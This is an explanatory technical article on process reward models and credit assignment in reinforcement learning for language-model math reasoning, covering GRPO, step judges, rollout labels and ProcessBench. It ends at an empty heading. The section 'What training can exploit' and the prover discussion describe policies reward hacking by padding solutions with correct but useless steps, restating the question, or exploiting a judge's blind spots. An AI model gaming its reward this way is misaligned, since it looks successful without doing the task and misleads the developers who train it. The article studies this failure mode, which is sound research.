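# Using a language model to judge the contribution of individual reasoning steps

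## How a model can judge reasoning steps, and why training needs it

Large language models write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and they do better on mathematical problems when they write out their working before answering. Developers strengthen this ability with reinforcement learning. The model being trained, known as the policy, writes several complete solutions, called rollouts, to the same problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one, and the training algorithm makes the text of successful rollouts more probable and the text of failed ones less probable. A reward based only on the final answer is called an outcome reward. It takes very little compute and leaves little room for cheating, but it provides no information about the working. A language model, either a second one or the policy itself, can provide that information by judging the working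 step by step, and developers can use its judgements to determine which parts of the solution training reinforces.

### One reward for a whole solution

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes a DeepMind model's solution to a grade-school math problem. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask two times every time he goes out, he goes out three times a day, and the model has to find how many masks he uses every two days. In the first line, the model correctly multiplies 3 by 2 to get 6 masks a day. In the second, it writes that "there are 2 days in a day" and multiplies 6 by 2 to get 12. Twelve is the correct answer, so the solution receives the full outcome reward.

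They picked this example because it was especially bad, but this kind of error was not rare. For one of their models, trained only on final answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the solutions that reached the correct answer (7.9% if both raters had to object, 31.7% if just one did). The figure was 11.4% for a model trained to imitate human-written solutions, although the two models got nearly the same share of final answers wrong.

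Deciding how much each step is responsible for the outcome, and so how strongly to reinforce or discourage it, is the credit assignment problem. ("Responsible" can mean several things here, and the choice between them matters later.) A widely used training algorithm does not attempt it. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024). An older algorithm, PPO, trains a second network next to the policy to estimate, at every token, how well the solution is going. That network is usually about as large as the policy, and since the reward tends to arrive only at the last token, it is hard to make the estimates in between accurate. GRPO drops the network and compares rollouts for the same problem with one another:

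advantage of a rollout = (its reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

The advantage determines how far the algorithm raises or lowers a token's probability, and GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. *DeepSeekMath* applied the advantage formula to scores from a learned reward model, and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) still uses that formula, but with scores from a rule-based answer checker.

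Suppose the mask solution is rollout A, and the policy also wrote a rollout B with the same first line, followed by "6 + 2 = 8 masks in two days". A earns a reward of 1 and B earns 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token in A gets an advantage of +1 and every token in B gets −1. The correct first line is identical in both, so training raises its probability for A and lowers it for B. Training also raises the probability of A's line about two days in a day. This happens because the algorithm treats the entire response as a single action, a simplification described in *CAPO* (Xie, Shi and colleagues, 2025).

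Averaging over many rollouts partly corrects for giving every token the same advantage. A line that raises the chance of success appears more often in successful solutions, so over time training raises its probability more than it lowers it. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, calls the uniform advantage a crude approximation that still works for shorter solutions. But solutions have grown longer. Zhang puts the range at about 500 tokens for grade-school problems and 30,000 or more for hard competition mathematics, and GRPO assigns a single advantage to all the tokens in a solution. Averaging also doesn't help with the line about two days in a day. That line leads to the right answer, so an outcome reward will keep reinforcing it however many rollouts the policy writes.

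Outcome rewards also provide no training signal when the rollouts in a group are all right or all wrong, because every reward then equals the group's mean. The training described in *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) therefore keeps only groups with at least one right and one wrong solution. A model that judges steps could still distinguish better solutions from worse ones in a group whose rollouts all have the same outcome. Xie and colleagues found its signal most useful late in training, when such agreement is common.

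### Rewards for single steps

A process reward is given for an individual reasoning step, and a model that supplies such rewards is a process reward model (PRM). Blog posts had discussed the distinction between outcome and process before Uesato and colleagues studied it experimentally. They asked people to mark the first major mistake in each of 1,560 sampled solutions. Steps before the mistake counted as correct, and all steps from the mistake onward counted as incorrect. They trained a PRM on these labels and used it to build solutions for training the policy. At each step, the policy proposed 96 candidates and they kept the one the PRM scored highest, continuing until they reached an answer. They then fine-tuned the policy on these solutions.

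One of their findings complicates the case for step labels. They also trained a reward model only on whether final answers were right. Its step-by-step predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, while the final-answer labels it learned from agreed with them 77% of the time. They guess that recognising a sound step is easier for the model than working out the answer internally. They caution that the result may hold only in domains where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

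A year later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) repeated the comparison at OpenAI in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, with harder problems and far more human labels. They used the judge only to pick the best of many finished solutions, not to train the policy by reinforcement learning. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to choose from, the step-trained judge picked a correct one 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for the answer-trained judge. They attributed the difference to credit assignment. Most solutions to hard problems contain an error somewhere, so knowing that a solution failed gives little information, while a step label shows where the error is.

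*DeepSeekMath* brought the idea into GRPO. In its process variant a PRM scores every step of every rollout in the group, the algorithm subtracts the mean of all these scores and divides by their standard deviation, and a token's advantage is the sum of the results for its own step and all later ones. Suppose a judge gives 1 to a right line and 0 to a wrong one. The mask example then comes out like this:

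| Line | Correct? | Advantage from the outcome reward | Advantage from step rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, line 1: 3 × 2 = 6 a day | yes | +1 | 0 |
| A, line 2: "2 days in a day", 6 × 2 = 12 | no | +1 | −1 |
| B, line 1: 3 × 2 = 6 a day | yes | −1 | 0 |
| B, line 2: 6 + 2 = 8 | no | −1 | −1 |

The credit now separates the sound lines from the unsound ones, but A and B get identical credit although only A answers the question correctly. Xie and colleagues use both the final answer and the judge's verdict on each step. A correct final answer gives every token of the solution 2 points, and a token loses 1 point if the judge flags its step as wrong, so line 1 of rollout A would get 2 and line 2 would get 1. They gave the answer the larger weight so that any solution with a right answer ranks above any solution with a wrong one.

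### Two kinds of judge

A scoring judge returns a number. Given the mask problem and line 1 of rollout A, it might return 0.96, and given both lines, it might return 0.07. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score as r = σ(f(x, s)), where x is the problem, s is the solution up to and including the step being judged, f is the model's raw output, and σ is a function that maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. One pass over the whole solution gives a score after every step. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) gives a real example in which the scores stay high and flat across two correct steps, then drop sharply at the third, which contains the error. Some judges return a plus or minus sign instead of a number. Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *STEPWISER*, class these with the scoring judges because they also return only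 a verdict.

A generative judge writes an analysis before giving its verdict. Xiong and colleagues give the judge the problem, the earlier steps and the new step, and ask it to look for explicit errors and explain its reasoning before ending with "Positive" or "Negative". For line 2 of rollout A, it might write that the line is meant to convert the daily figure to a two-day figure, that a day does not contain two days, and that the product happens to be right, and then end with "Negative". Xie and colleagues instead give their judge the complete solution and ask for all the wrong steps at once. For rollout A, the useful part of its output would be the number of the wrong line, 2. They can also sample several critiques and penalise only the steps that all of them flag, or those that a majority flag. Requiring all of them to agree spares more correct steps but misses more wrong ones. Where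 training needs a graded score, Zheng and colleagues describe how to calculate one from the judge's probabilities for the words "yes" and "no".

The written analysis gives people something to check and lets the judge spend more computation on a difficult step. It is also slow, and it introduces failures that a single score doesn't have. *Process Reward Models That Think* (Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) tested reasoning models as judges without special training. Some tried to solve the problem from scratch instead of checking the solution, and some got stuck in loops and never reached a verdict. Even when it judged accurately, one 14-billion-parameter model typically needed up to 3,000 tokens to check a solution that may be much shorter.

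### Where one step ends

A step is a part of the solution that gets its own verdict from the judge, so the way a solution is divided affects training. For example, line 2 of rollout A contains a false claim (two days in a day) and a true one (6 × 2 = 12). If the whole line is one step, a single verdict covers both claims, and training discourages a correct multiplication. If each claim is a separate step, the judge has to decide whether a correct calculation that follows a false premise counts as correct. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* points out that the first wrong step is easy to establish, but that nobody has clearly defined correctness for the steps after it. Lightman and colleagues avoided the question by giving their judge no labels beyond the first error.

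Both early experiments split solutions into steps at line breaks, and Lightman and colleagues first fine-tuned their model to write one step per line. Without such preparation, line breaks mark steps poorly. Xiong and colleagues split solutions at blank lines, a common practice, and found that this often separates an equation from the sentence that introduces it. A judge given "Similarly, for the second term, we have:" as a step has nothing to verify.

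Xiong and colleagues instead trained the policy to mark its own steps. They asked a larger model to divide correct solutions into chunks that each serve one purpose, then fine-tuned the policy on the result. For a model with 1.5 billion parameters, the average number of steps fell from 9.6 to 6.0, and accuracy on a standard test set barely changed (44.2% before, 44.7% after). Having fewer steps reduces the number of judgements needed, but labelling each step by sampling 16 continuations from it still took about 14 days on eight data-centre GPUs for their 7-billion-parameter model. Splitting at blank lines looks impractical for models that reason at length before answering, where they counted more than 150 steps per solution, of about 30 tokens each. They did not run experiments on such models because they lacked the computing power.

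Steps can also be too coarse. If the whole solution is one step, every token again gets the same credit and the judge adds no detail.

### What training can exploit

Suppose rollout A opened with one more line, "Tyrion goes out three times a day", which only repeats the problem. A good judge would mark the line correct, since it is true. Under the summed step rewards of *DeepSeekMath*, that line gets an advantage of +0.41, while line 1 of rollout B, which contributes to the solution, drops from 0 to −0.41. Training would therefore reinforce the padding. This is reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward by exploiting errors in how the reward is computed, without doing the intended task better. The error here is in the formula, which rewards the number of correct steps, rather than in the judge.

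Xie and colleagues saw a version of this when they set the penalty for wrong steps too high relative to the reward for the answer. Responses grew longer and the reward per token rose, but the final answers became less accurate. The policy had drifted towards long runs of simple, correct steps, so they gave the final answer more weight.

A policy can also exploit the judge's mistakes. An answer checker compares two expressions, but a step judge is a learned model with biases and blind spots, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy can use these to raise its reward without reasoning better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) says that a learned step judge makes the reward gameable again, after checkable answers had removed that problem. The risk should grow as training proceeds. In *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, Pan, Liang and Lin (2026) explain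 that each update can move the policy's output further from the kind of text the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

Evaluating a step judge involves three questions. The first is whether its verdicts agree with those of people who check the same steps. The second is whether a policy trained on the credit it assigns improves more than one trained on final answers alone. The third is whether the judge remains reliable when training optimizes against it over many updates and reinforces whatever it wrongly accepts. Agreement with people does not settle the other two questions, because people can only check the judge on solutions that some policy has already written.

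## Theory: what it means for a step to deserve credit

People who work on step rewards use "credit" for three different quantities: whether a step is correct, how much it changes the probability that the solution ends in the right answer, and how the outcome would have differed if the policy had written another step in its place. A judge can be accurate about any one of these and badly wrong about the other two.

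### Two steps on which the meanings disagree

Suppose the policy opens its solution to the mask problem (two changes per outing, three outings a day) in one of three ways. In 70% of rollouts it multiplies 3 by 2, and then reaches the right answer with probability 0.90. In 20% it first writes "Tyrion goes out three times a day", and then succeeds with probability 0.80. In the other 10% it adds 3 and 2 to get 5 masks a day, and succeeds with probability 0.10. Its probability of success before it writes anything is the weighted average of these, 0.80. The line that repeats the problem is therefore correct but useless, because it leaves the probability at 0.80.

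*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) contains a real case of a wrong step that the policy later repairs. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model was asked how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It reasoned that five base-16 digits at four binary digits each make 20. The correct answer is 19, because the leading 6 is 110 in binary, with no zero in front. Later the model converted the number to decimal, got 19, wrote that the two results conflicted, rechecked its arithmetic and explained the missing zero. *Thought Anchors* estimated the model's chance of success at each sentence by sampling 100 continuations from it. That chance fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, while the model was working towards 20, and jumped at sentence 13, where the conversion to decimal began.

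Suppose that in this case (the numbers are invented) the policy argues for 20 two times out of three and then succeeds with probability 0.45. Otherwise it converts to decimal at once and succeeds with probability 0.90, so its probability of success before the step is 0.60.

| Meaning of credit | Repeating the problem | Arguing for 20, repaired later |
|---|---|---|
| Is the step correct? | yes | no |
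| Change in the probability of success | 0 | −0.15 |
| Difference from another step | −0.10 against multiplying at once, +0.70 against the wrong sum | −0.45 against converting to decimal |

If the policy always repaired its mistake about the 20 digits, the step would cost nothing in success and would still be false.

The change in success from a step equals (1 − p) times the difference between that step and the policy's other options, where p is the probability that the policy writes the step. This is because the probability of success before the step is an average over everything the policy might write next, including the step itself. Suppose the policy writes a step 95% of the time, and the probability of success is 0.80 after it and 0.20 after anything else. The difference is 0.60, but the change is only 0.03. The small number is reasonable for training, because there is little room to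 make the step more probable, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know which steps the answer depends on.

Bogdan and colleagues compared each sentence only with replacements that had a different meaning. They measured the distance between the two resulting distributions of final answers, which shows how much the answers changed but not whether they improved. Across 20 solutions to ten hard problems, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier work scored higher than sentences that calculated. *Thought Branches* (2025) reports that reasoning models often regenerate an idea a few sentences after someone removes it, so replacing one sentence can understate how much the idea matters. To correct for this, it counts only the continuations in which the idea never returns.

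Researchers disagree about which quantity a step judge should report. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) uses "process reward model" only for a model that judges whether a step is correct, and calls one that predicts future success a "value model". *Reasoning Language Models* (2025) notes that the literature often blurs the two, and that a purely local judgement of a step leaves out its long-run contribution. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) argues against correctness as the target, on the grounds that step rewards exist to produce more right answers and a policy may need to write simple, repetitive or even incorrect steps before it finds one.

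That argument works if only the final answer matters. In the mask solution, the line claiming that "there are 2 days in a day" raises the probability of success to nearly 1. A reward for raising that probability therefore reinforces the line, and only a judge that checks whether the step is correct would penalise it.

### Step value and its sampling noise

The step value is the probability that the policy reaches a correct answer when it continues from that step. Nobody can read it off the text, but sampling gives an estimate. The policy writes M continuations from the step, a program checks their final answers, and the share that are right is the estimate:

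estimated step value = (number of correct continuations) ÷ M

This share is called a rollout label when it is used as a training label for a judge. *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (2026) distinguishes the soft label, which is the share itself, from a hard label, which is 1 if at least one continuation succeeds and 0 otherwise.

Each continuation either succeeds or fails, so the standard error of the estimated step value is √(q(1 − q)/M), where q is the true value and M is the number of continuations. With M = 16 and q = 0.5, that is 0.125. Credit depends on the difference between the values of two steps, or between the values before and after one step, so it is affected by the errors of both estimates. If both true values are near 0.5, the standard error of the difference is about 0.18, so a step that raises the true chance of success from 0.50 to 0.60 will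 often look harmful. Reducing that standard error to 0.05 would take 200 continuations from each point.

Hard labels, which mark a step "correct" if at least one sampled continuation succeeds, can hide how unlikely success is from that step. If the policy succeeds only one time in ten from some step, the chance that at least one of 16 continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.9^16, or about 81%. Most such steps would get the label "correct", and drawing more continuations would give even more of them that label.

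Even a perfect estimate would answer only one of the three questions. *SCAN* (2025) notes that a rollout label measures the potential of whichever model writes the continuations. That model may be weak enough to fail from a sound step or strong enough to recover from a wrong one. How often rollout labels differ from human verdicts has to be measured.

Training a judge on rollout labels helps with the sampling noise. Cross-entropy, the usual loss function, is smallest when the judge's score equals the average label for steps of that kind, so a judge trained on many similar steps can be more accurate than any single label. Averaging cannot remove a difference between step value and correctness, because the mean of that difference is not zero.

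### Credit from rollouts, without a judge

If step value is the target, a developer can skip the judge and sample the continuations during training. Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *VinePPO*, did this. For every step of a training solution they gave the text so far back to the current policy, sampled nine continuations and averaged their rewards. The advantage of a step is then

advantage = estimated value after the step − estimated value before it

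and every token in the step receives it. (At the last step, the actual reward takes the place of the value after.) They used the extra continuations only for these estimates and did not train on them. The rest of the algorithm is PPO, whose second network normally supplies the values.

These advantages, summed over a whole solution, equal the final reward minus the initial probability of success. A line that only repeats the problem leaves the value unchanged, so it earns nothing on average. This removes the incentive to pad that exists when an algorithm sums a positive score for every correct step.

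PPO's network estimates the value of a step less accurately than nine sampled continuations do. Kazemnejad and colleagues compared both with a reference estimate from 256 continuations per step, which has a standard error of about 0.03 at most. The network's predictions came within 0.05 of the reference at most 65% of the time, compared with 70–90% for the nine-continuation estimates. When used to pick the highest-valued of five possible next steps, the network did little better than chance for most of training. Kazemnejad and colleagues also found that most steps barely change the probability of success, which may explain why algorithms that give every token the same advantage do as well as they do.

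On grade-school and competition mathematics, with models of 1.1 and 7 billion parameters, the method reached higher test accuracy than PPO and GRPO. Each training iteration was slower than PPO's, by up to five times for the small model and two for the large one. But the method needed far fewer iterations, so it matched PPO's best accuracy in about a third of the time for the small model and two-thirds for the large one. Using more continuations per step helped, but small numbers also worked. Noise in a single estimate matters less here than when judging a single step, because the estimates are unbiased and training averages over many of them.

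The main limitation is the amount of sampling that long solutions require. A solution with 150 steps would need about 1,350 continuations, each potentially thousands of tokens long. The method also needs a known final answer to check against. A trained judge replaces the continuations with a prediction, but it may err in the same direction every time.

### Progress under a second policy

Setlur and colleagues also define credit as a change in the probability of success, but they measure the change under a different policy, which they call the prover. A step's total reward is

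Q + αA

where Q is the step value for the policy being trained, A is the change in success that the step brings about for the prover, and α is a weight. The judge is a model trained to predict A.

Using the policy itself as the prover would only rescale the update, because the training algorithm already raises the probability of steps in proportion to how much they improve the policy's own success. This is consistent with the results of Kazemnejad and colleagues, who estimated the ordinary update with less noise. A separate prover instead changes which steps the update reinforces, but only if each step gets credit for its own gain alone. If a step also received the prover's gains from all later steps, the sum would equal the final reward minus a term that does not depend on the step, and the prover would have no effect on the update on average.

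A convenient prover is the policy with several attempts. Suppose it writes four continuations from a given step and a perfect checker picks a correct one if there is any. Its probability of success is then

1 − (1 − Q)^4

If a step raises Q from 0.10 to 0.50, the prover's chance of success rises from 0.34 to 0.94, a gain of about 0.59. If another step lowers Q from 0.60 to 0.55, the prover's chance falls from 0.974 to 0.959, a loss of about 0.015. The gain is 8 times the loss under the policy's own values and nearly 40 times the loss under the prover's. The prover's four attempts magnify changes where Q is below about 0.37 and shrink them above that. The reward therefore goes mainly to steps that give a nearly hopeless solution a reasonable chance of success, even if that solution later fails.

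A prover that is too strong or too weak cannot distinguish good steps from bad ones. As the number of attempts grows, a prover's success rate approaches 1 from nearly every step, while a prover that is too weak fails from every step. Setlur and colleagues prove a lower bound on the policy's improvement under an idealised training rule. The bound rises with how much A varies between the steps the policy might write, and falls if the prover ranks those steps very differently from the policy. The prover does not need to be better at mathematics than the policy. In experiments that used judges to guide a search through partial solutions, four attempts worked better than two or 32, and a 27-billion-parameter policy did better with a 9-billion-parameter prover than with itself as the prover.

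In reinforcement learning with models of 2 and 9 billion parameters, the paper reports test accuracy more than 7% above training on outcome rewards alone, and about six times the sample efficiency for the smaller model. The 2-billion-parameter prover was the better choice for both models. The paper also tests rewarding a strong prover's level of success after a step instead of the change in that level. The resulting policies wrote nothing but rephrasings of the question. A strong prover can solve the problem from a rephrasing, so these correct but useless steps scored highly.

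### Two other definitions

In *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025), the judge predicts h(t), the probability that step t enters a wrong state, given that no earlier step did. A wrong state is one from which the solution can no longer reach the right answer. The probability of success is the product of the terms 1 − h(t) over all steps, and the reward for step t is log(1 − h(t)). If a two-step solution has h = 0.1 at the first step and 0.5 at the second, its probability of success is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, and the rewards are −0.11 and −0.69.

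No step can earn a positive reward, so a harmless repetition gets 0 and padding gains nothing. The definition is lenient about repaired mistakes, because a right final answer means that no wrong state occurred. Training then pushes h(t) down at every step, including the false ones. The formula comes from potential-based shaping, a standard way of adding step rewards without changing which policy is best. But that guarantee applies to step rewards that are added to a true outcome reward. Used alone, the step rewards add up to the log of the judge's own estimate of success, which a policy can also raise by misleading the judge.

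Measuring information gain requires no separate judge. *Stepwise Intrinsic Rewards for Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures the average log-probability per token that the policy assigns to the known answer after each step. A step's reward is the amount by which this value exceeds its previous maximum, or zero if it doesn't. The rewards for a solution add up to the highest value reached minus the starting value, so the policy can't gain extra reward by lowering the answer's probability and raising it again.

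They state that this is not a reward for correctness, and they combine it with outcome and format rewards and with further training on the policy's own correct solutions. The combination beat GRPO with outcome and format rewards on all eight datasets they tried, but these were single runs, and the comparison doesn't isolate the contribution of the step credit. The measure may also miss the best steps, because it tests how probable the answer is immediately after a step. A similar test by Bogdan and colleagues, which forced the model to answer at once, missed the decisive sentence 13 because the conversion that sentence began was not yet finished.

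### When a comparison identifies a cause

Several of these definitions make a claim about causes, that a step made success more or less likely. Zhang, in the survey of credit assignment, sets out what it takes to establish such a claim and defines the credit of a step as

E[reward with the actual step − reward with a reference step], from the same state

The researcher has to specify the distribution the reference step is drawn from, the policy that generates the continuations, the length limit, the answer checker and how randomness is handled. Changing any of these changes the quantity being measured, just as the credit for repeating the mask problem was −0.10 or +0.70 depending on the alternative step it was compared with.

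Zhang shows that the comparison works if one can restore the system to its exact state before the step. From that state, one runs the system onward once with the actual step and once with a reference step, under the same declared conditions, then repeats the whole procedure. The average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of the credit. Using the same random numbers in both branches can reduce the noise but does not change what the average converges to.

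The negative result concerns records of past behaviour, with no restoring. Suppose a fair coin sets a hidden state to 1 or 0. The record does not contain it, but the policy's action always matches it, and the reward is always 1. Anyone who reads the record sees the same text, two different actions and constant success. Two different worlds would produce exactly this record:

| World | Hidden state | Reward for action 1 | Reward for action 0 |
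|---|---|---|---|
| X | 1 | 1 (seen) | 0 |
| X | 0 | 1 | 1 (seen) |
| Y | 1 | 1 (seen) | 1 |
| Y | 0 | 0 | 1 (seen) |

In world X, action 1 always succeeds and action 0 succeeds half the time, so the credit for choosing action 1 over action 0 is +1/2. In world Y, the credit for the same choice is −1/2. No method that uses only the text, the action and the outcome can distinguish X from Y, however much data it has. Past records can still identify credit under extra assumptions, mainly that both actions sometimes occur in the same state and that nothing hidden influences both the choice and the reward.

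Zhang concludes that the verdicts of judges and process reward models are proxies until someone calibrates them against continuations or interventions. A judge's prediction from the text may be useful, but a plausible explanation of why a step mattered is not evidence that it did. This conclusion applies to judges of causal credit. If a judge only has to decide whether 3 × 2 = 6, its verdict should be checked against a careful human reader's, because continuations test how a step affects the outcome, not whether it is correct.

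### How far this applies to written reasoning

The counterexample depends on a hidden state that affects both the action and the reward. Such a state can easily arise when an agent uses tools, for example if a server or file has changed since the log was written. There is much less hidden state when a model solves a mathematics problem in text. Its next-token probabilities depend on its weights and the text so far, so a researcher who has both can restart the model from any step.

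In practice the restart is slightly inexact. While it writes, a model stores intermediate results for the tokens it has processed in the KV cache. Giving it the text again means recomputing that cache, and the rounding can differ. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) found no effect in a short test, where each of six models produced the same 30 tokens with the cache as with full recomputation. *Stage-Replay Divergence Follows the KV Cache* (2026) rebuilt the cache token by token for texts of up to 4,642 tokens, and the copy matched the original bit for bit in all 12 cases. Neither test used the large mixed batches in which ordinary inference software processes requests.

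Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured the effect on credit itself under those ordinary conditions. On grade-school problems, he looked at tokens where the model's two most probable choices were close. For each, he estimated the difference in success rate between the token the model wrote and the alternative, using four continuations per token in the main experiment. He made each estimate three times, twice from the stored cache and then once by giving the model the text afresh. Excluding cases where all three estimates were zero, the two cache runs disagreed about the sign (positive, negative or zero) 15.1% of the time, and the fresh-text run disagreed with the first cache run 33.8% of the time.

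Most of these disagreements were moves to or from exactly zero, which is common when an estimate rests on so few continuations. Credit flipped between positive and negative in 3.9% of cases, compared with 1.1% for the repeated run. The average shift was −0.011, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. All three passes agreed exactly when the inference software fixed the order of the arithmetic, so rounding caused the disagreements, not missing information. (Matteson develops a tool for saving model states, though his preferred remedy is this third-party fix.) The errors still matter to anyone who picks out individual tokens as decisive. At a typical threshold, the tokens selected from the two kinds of replay overlapped by only 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.84 for the repeated run.

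For written reasoning, Zhang's impossibility result matters little. These rounding errors add noise to single estimates, but unlike the hidden coin, they show no sign of bias, so they largely cancel in an average over many steps. Anyone with the policy's weights and a way to check answers can use the positive result. A developer could take a few hundred steps, sample continuations with and without each one, and test whether the judge's scores predict the difference. Matteson's entire study cost less than $10 in rented computing, although long solutions to hard problems would cost far more.

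Such a calibration would hold only for the policy that generated the continuations. Training changes which mistakes that policy can recover from, so it also changes the value of the same step. The mistake about the 20 digits does less harm once the policy has learned to check its results.

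## Benchmarks: how model judgements compare with human step labels

Correctness is the only one of the three meanings of credit that people can label just by reading a solution. Benchmarks for step judges therefore consist of solutions in which people have marked the mistakes, and a judge scores well if its judgements match theirs. How informative the score is depends on what people were asked to mark and how often they agreed with one another.

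### How people label steps

The best-known set of human step labels is PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues released with *Let's Verify Step by Step*. It contains about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions that a model based on GPT-4 wrote for 12,000 competition problems. Labellers called a step negative if it was incorrect, was unreasonable in context or contained a computation that was not easy to verify. They called any other step positive if it made progress towards the solution and neutral if it didn't. In the mask problem, "3 × 2 = 6 a day" would be positive, the line that only repeats the problem would probably be neutral, and the line about two days in a day would be negative.

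The labels therefore record something about a step's contribution as well as its correctness, but developers tend to discard the information about contribution. Lightman and colleagues got their best results by counting neutral steps as positive, and later teams have trained judges on the data in the same way.

The labellers saw the correct final answer, which sometimes helped them notice their own misunderstandings. They did not see a reference solution, because it might have biased them towards one method. In the main phase, which produced about 95% of the labels, a labeller stopped at the first negative step, so later steps have no labels. OpenAI mostly gave them solutions with a wrong final answer that its current judge rated highly, and it retrained the judge between rounds. As a result, only 14% of the solutions reach the right answer, although 73% of the labelled steps are correct.

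To join the main phase, labellers had to match the researchers' own labels at least 75% of the time on 30 test questions. The researchers used further test questions in each round to identify labellers whose work had slipped. This 75% is the minimum for admission, so it doesn't measure how often two labellers agreed.

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides 3,400 solutions for testing judges rather than training them. For each solution, the judge must identify the first wrong step or say that there is none. The problems come from GSM8K (grade-school problems) and the harder MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve open models wrote the solutions, and one of those models then divided them all into steps of similar size. A step counts as wrong if it contains a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misused concept, or a gap in the justification that affects whether the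 solution is valid.

### How often the experts agreed

The ProcessBench annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics but hesitated when they were unsure how to solve a problem, so Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. Three annotators labelled each candidate solution. If they disagreed, the team added up to two more, one at a time, until three gave the same verdict, and dropped the solution if no three of the five agreed. The team discarded about 30% of solutions during annotation.

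| Problem set | First three agreed, solution has an error | First three agreed, solution has no error | Right answers that contain a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 66.7% | 95.9% | 3.5% |
| MATH | 59.4% | 91.9% | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 52.8% | 85.0% | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 47.8% | 80.1% | 51.8% |

The agreement figures cover only the solutions that the team kept. The first three experts agreed on roughly 46% of all the solutions they read, including those the team dropped. Some of their disagreement may be about where an error begins rather than whether there is one, because two experts who name neighbouring steps count as disagreeing.

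The last column shows how often solutions with a right answer contained a wrong step, an error that an outcome reward misses. On the hardest problems, more than half of these solutions did.

### The ProcessBench score

Let a be the share of faulty solutions in which the judge names exactly the right step, and b the share of faultless solutions that it passes. The score is the harmonic mean of the two, which Zheng and colleagues call F1:

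score = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

A judge that passes everything scores 0 because a = 0, and a judge that always objects to the first step scores 0 because b = 0. A judge with 90% on one kind of solution and 50% on the other scores about 64, while the ordinary average is 70. If a judge returns numbers, the tester also has to choose the cutoff below which a step counts as wrong. Zheng and colleagues chose the cutoff that worked best on GSM8K, and *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* follows the same procedure, so judges that return numbers have a small advantage on that set.

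The agreement figures allow an estimate of how a single expert would score. When the first three experts agreed, all of them match the final label. When a fourth expert was needed, three-quarters of them match it, and when a fifth was needed, three-fifths do. On Omni-MATH, this averages 83% for faulty solutions and 94% for faultless ones, which gives a score of 88. The same calculation gives 94 for GSM8K, 92 for MATH and 90 for OlympiadBench, for an average of about 91 across the four. This estimate is generous because the experts' own votes decided the labels and solutions they could not agree on were excluded.

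### Which labels make the best judge

Human labels are expensive, so many developers train judges on rollout labels, which they compute from sampled continuations. A widely used recipe comes from *Math-Shepherd* (2023). Its labels on grade-school problems were 86% accurate when computed from four continuations per step by a 70-billion-parameter model. At that accuracy, if label errors were independent, all five labels in a five-step solution would be right only 47% of the time.

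In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Alibaba's Qwen team, which also built ProcessBench, compared 7-billion-parameter scoring judges trained on rollout labels, on labels written by the language model Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, and on PRM800K. The team tested each judge on ProcessBench and on choosing the best of eight finished solutions.

| Source of labels | Training examples | GSM8K score | Omni-MATH score | ProcessBench average | Right answers, best of eight |
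|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts, *Math-Shepherd* data | 440,000 | 62.5 | 7.7 | 28.9 | 64.3% |
| Rollouts, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 74.0 | 19.8 | 40.1 | 65.9% |
| Language model, Qwen's data | 860,000 | 60.9 | 36.1 | 46.5 | 65.3% |
| People, PRM800K | 264,000 | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 | 64.9% |

The two judges trained on Qwen's data give the cleanest comparison because they differ only in their training labels. Rollout labels worked better on easy problems and much worse on hard ones. On Omni-MATH, the judge trained on rollout labels passed 54% of the faultless solutions, compared with 95% for the judge trained on model-written labels. This is probably because, on hard problems, all eight continuations often fail even from a sound step, so the step is labelled wrong.

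The advantage of human labels is harder to interpret, because PRM800K's problems and solutions also differ. But the advantage is large, and it came from less than a third as many examples as the Qwen data. It also held on OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, although the human-labelled problems all came from MATH.

The Qwen team then kept only the solutions where the rollout labels and the model-written labels put the first error at the same step. This left about 40% of the data, and a judge trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the model-written labels. The team used the same filter for the judges it released, which scored 73.5 (7 billion parameters) and 78.3 (72 billion). The smaller one beat both the judge trained on human labels and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct itself, which scored 61.2 as a prompted judge. Combining two flawed sources of labels can therefore produce a better judge than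 using either one alone, presumably because their mistakes differ. More data may also have helped, since the experiments behind these judges started with 3 million examples.

After filtering, hard labels worked much better than soft ones. The best rule counted a step as correct if any of the eight continuations succeeded, and stricter thresholds made the judge worse. This makes sense for a judge of correctness, because a sound step in a hard problem can have a low chance of success, but not for a judge of step value.

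### Drift towards the final answer

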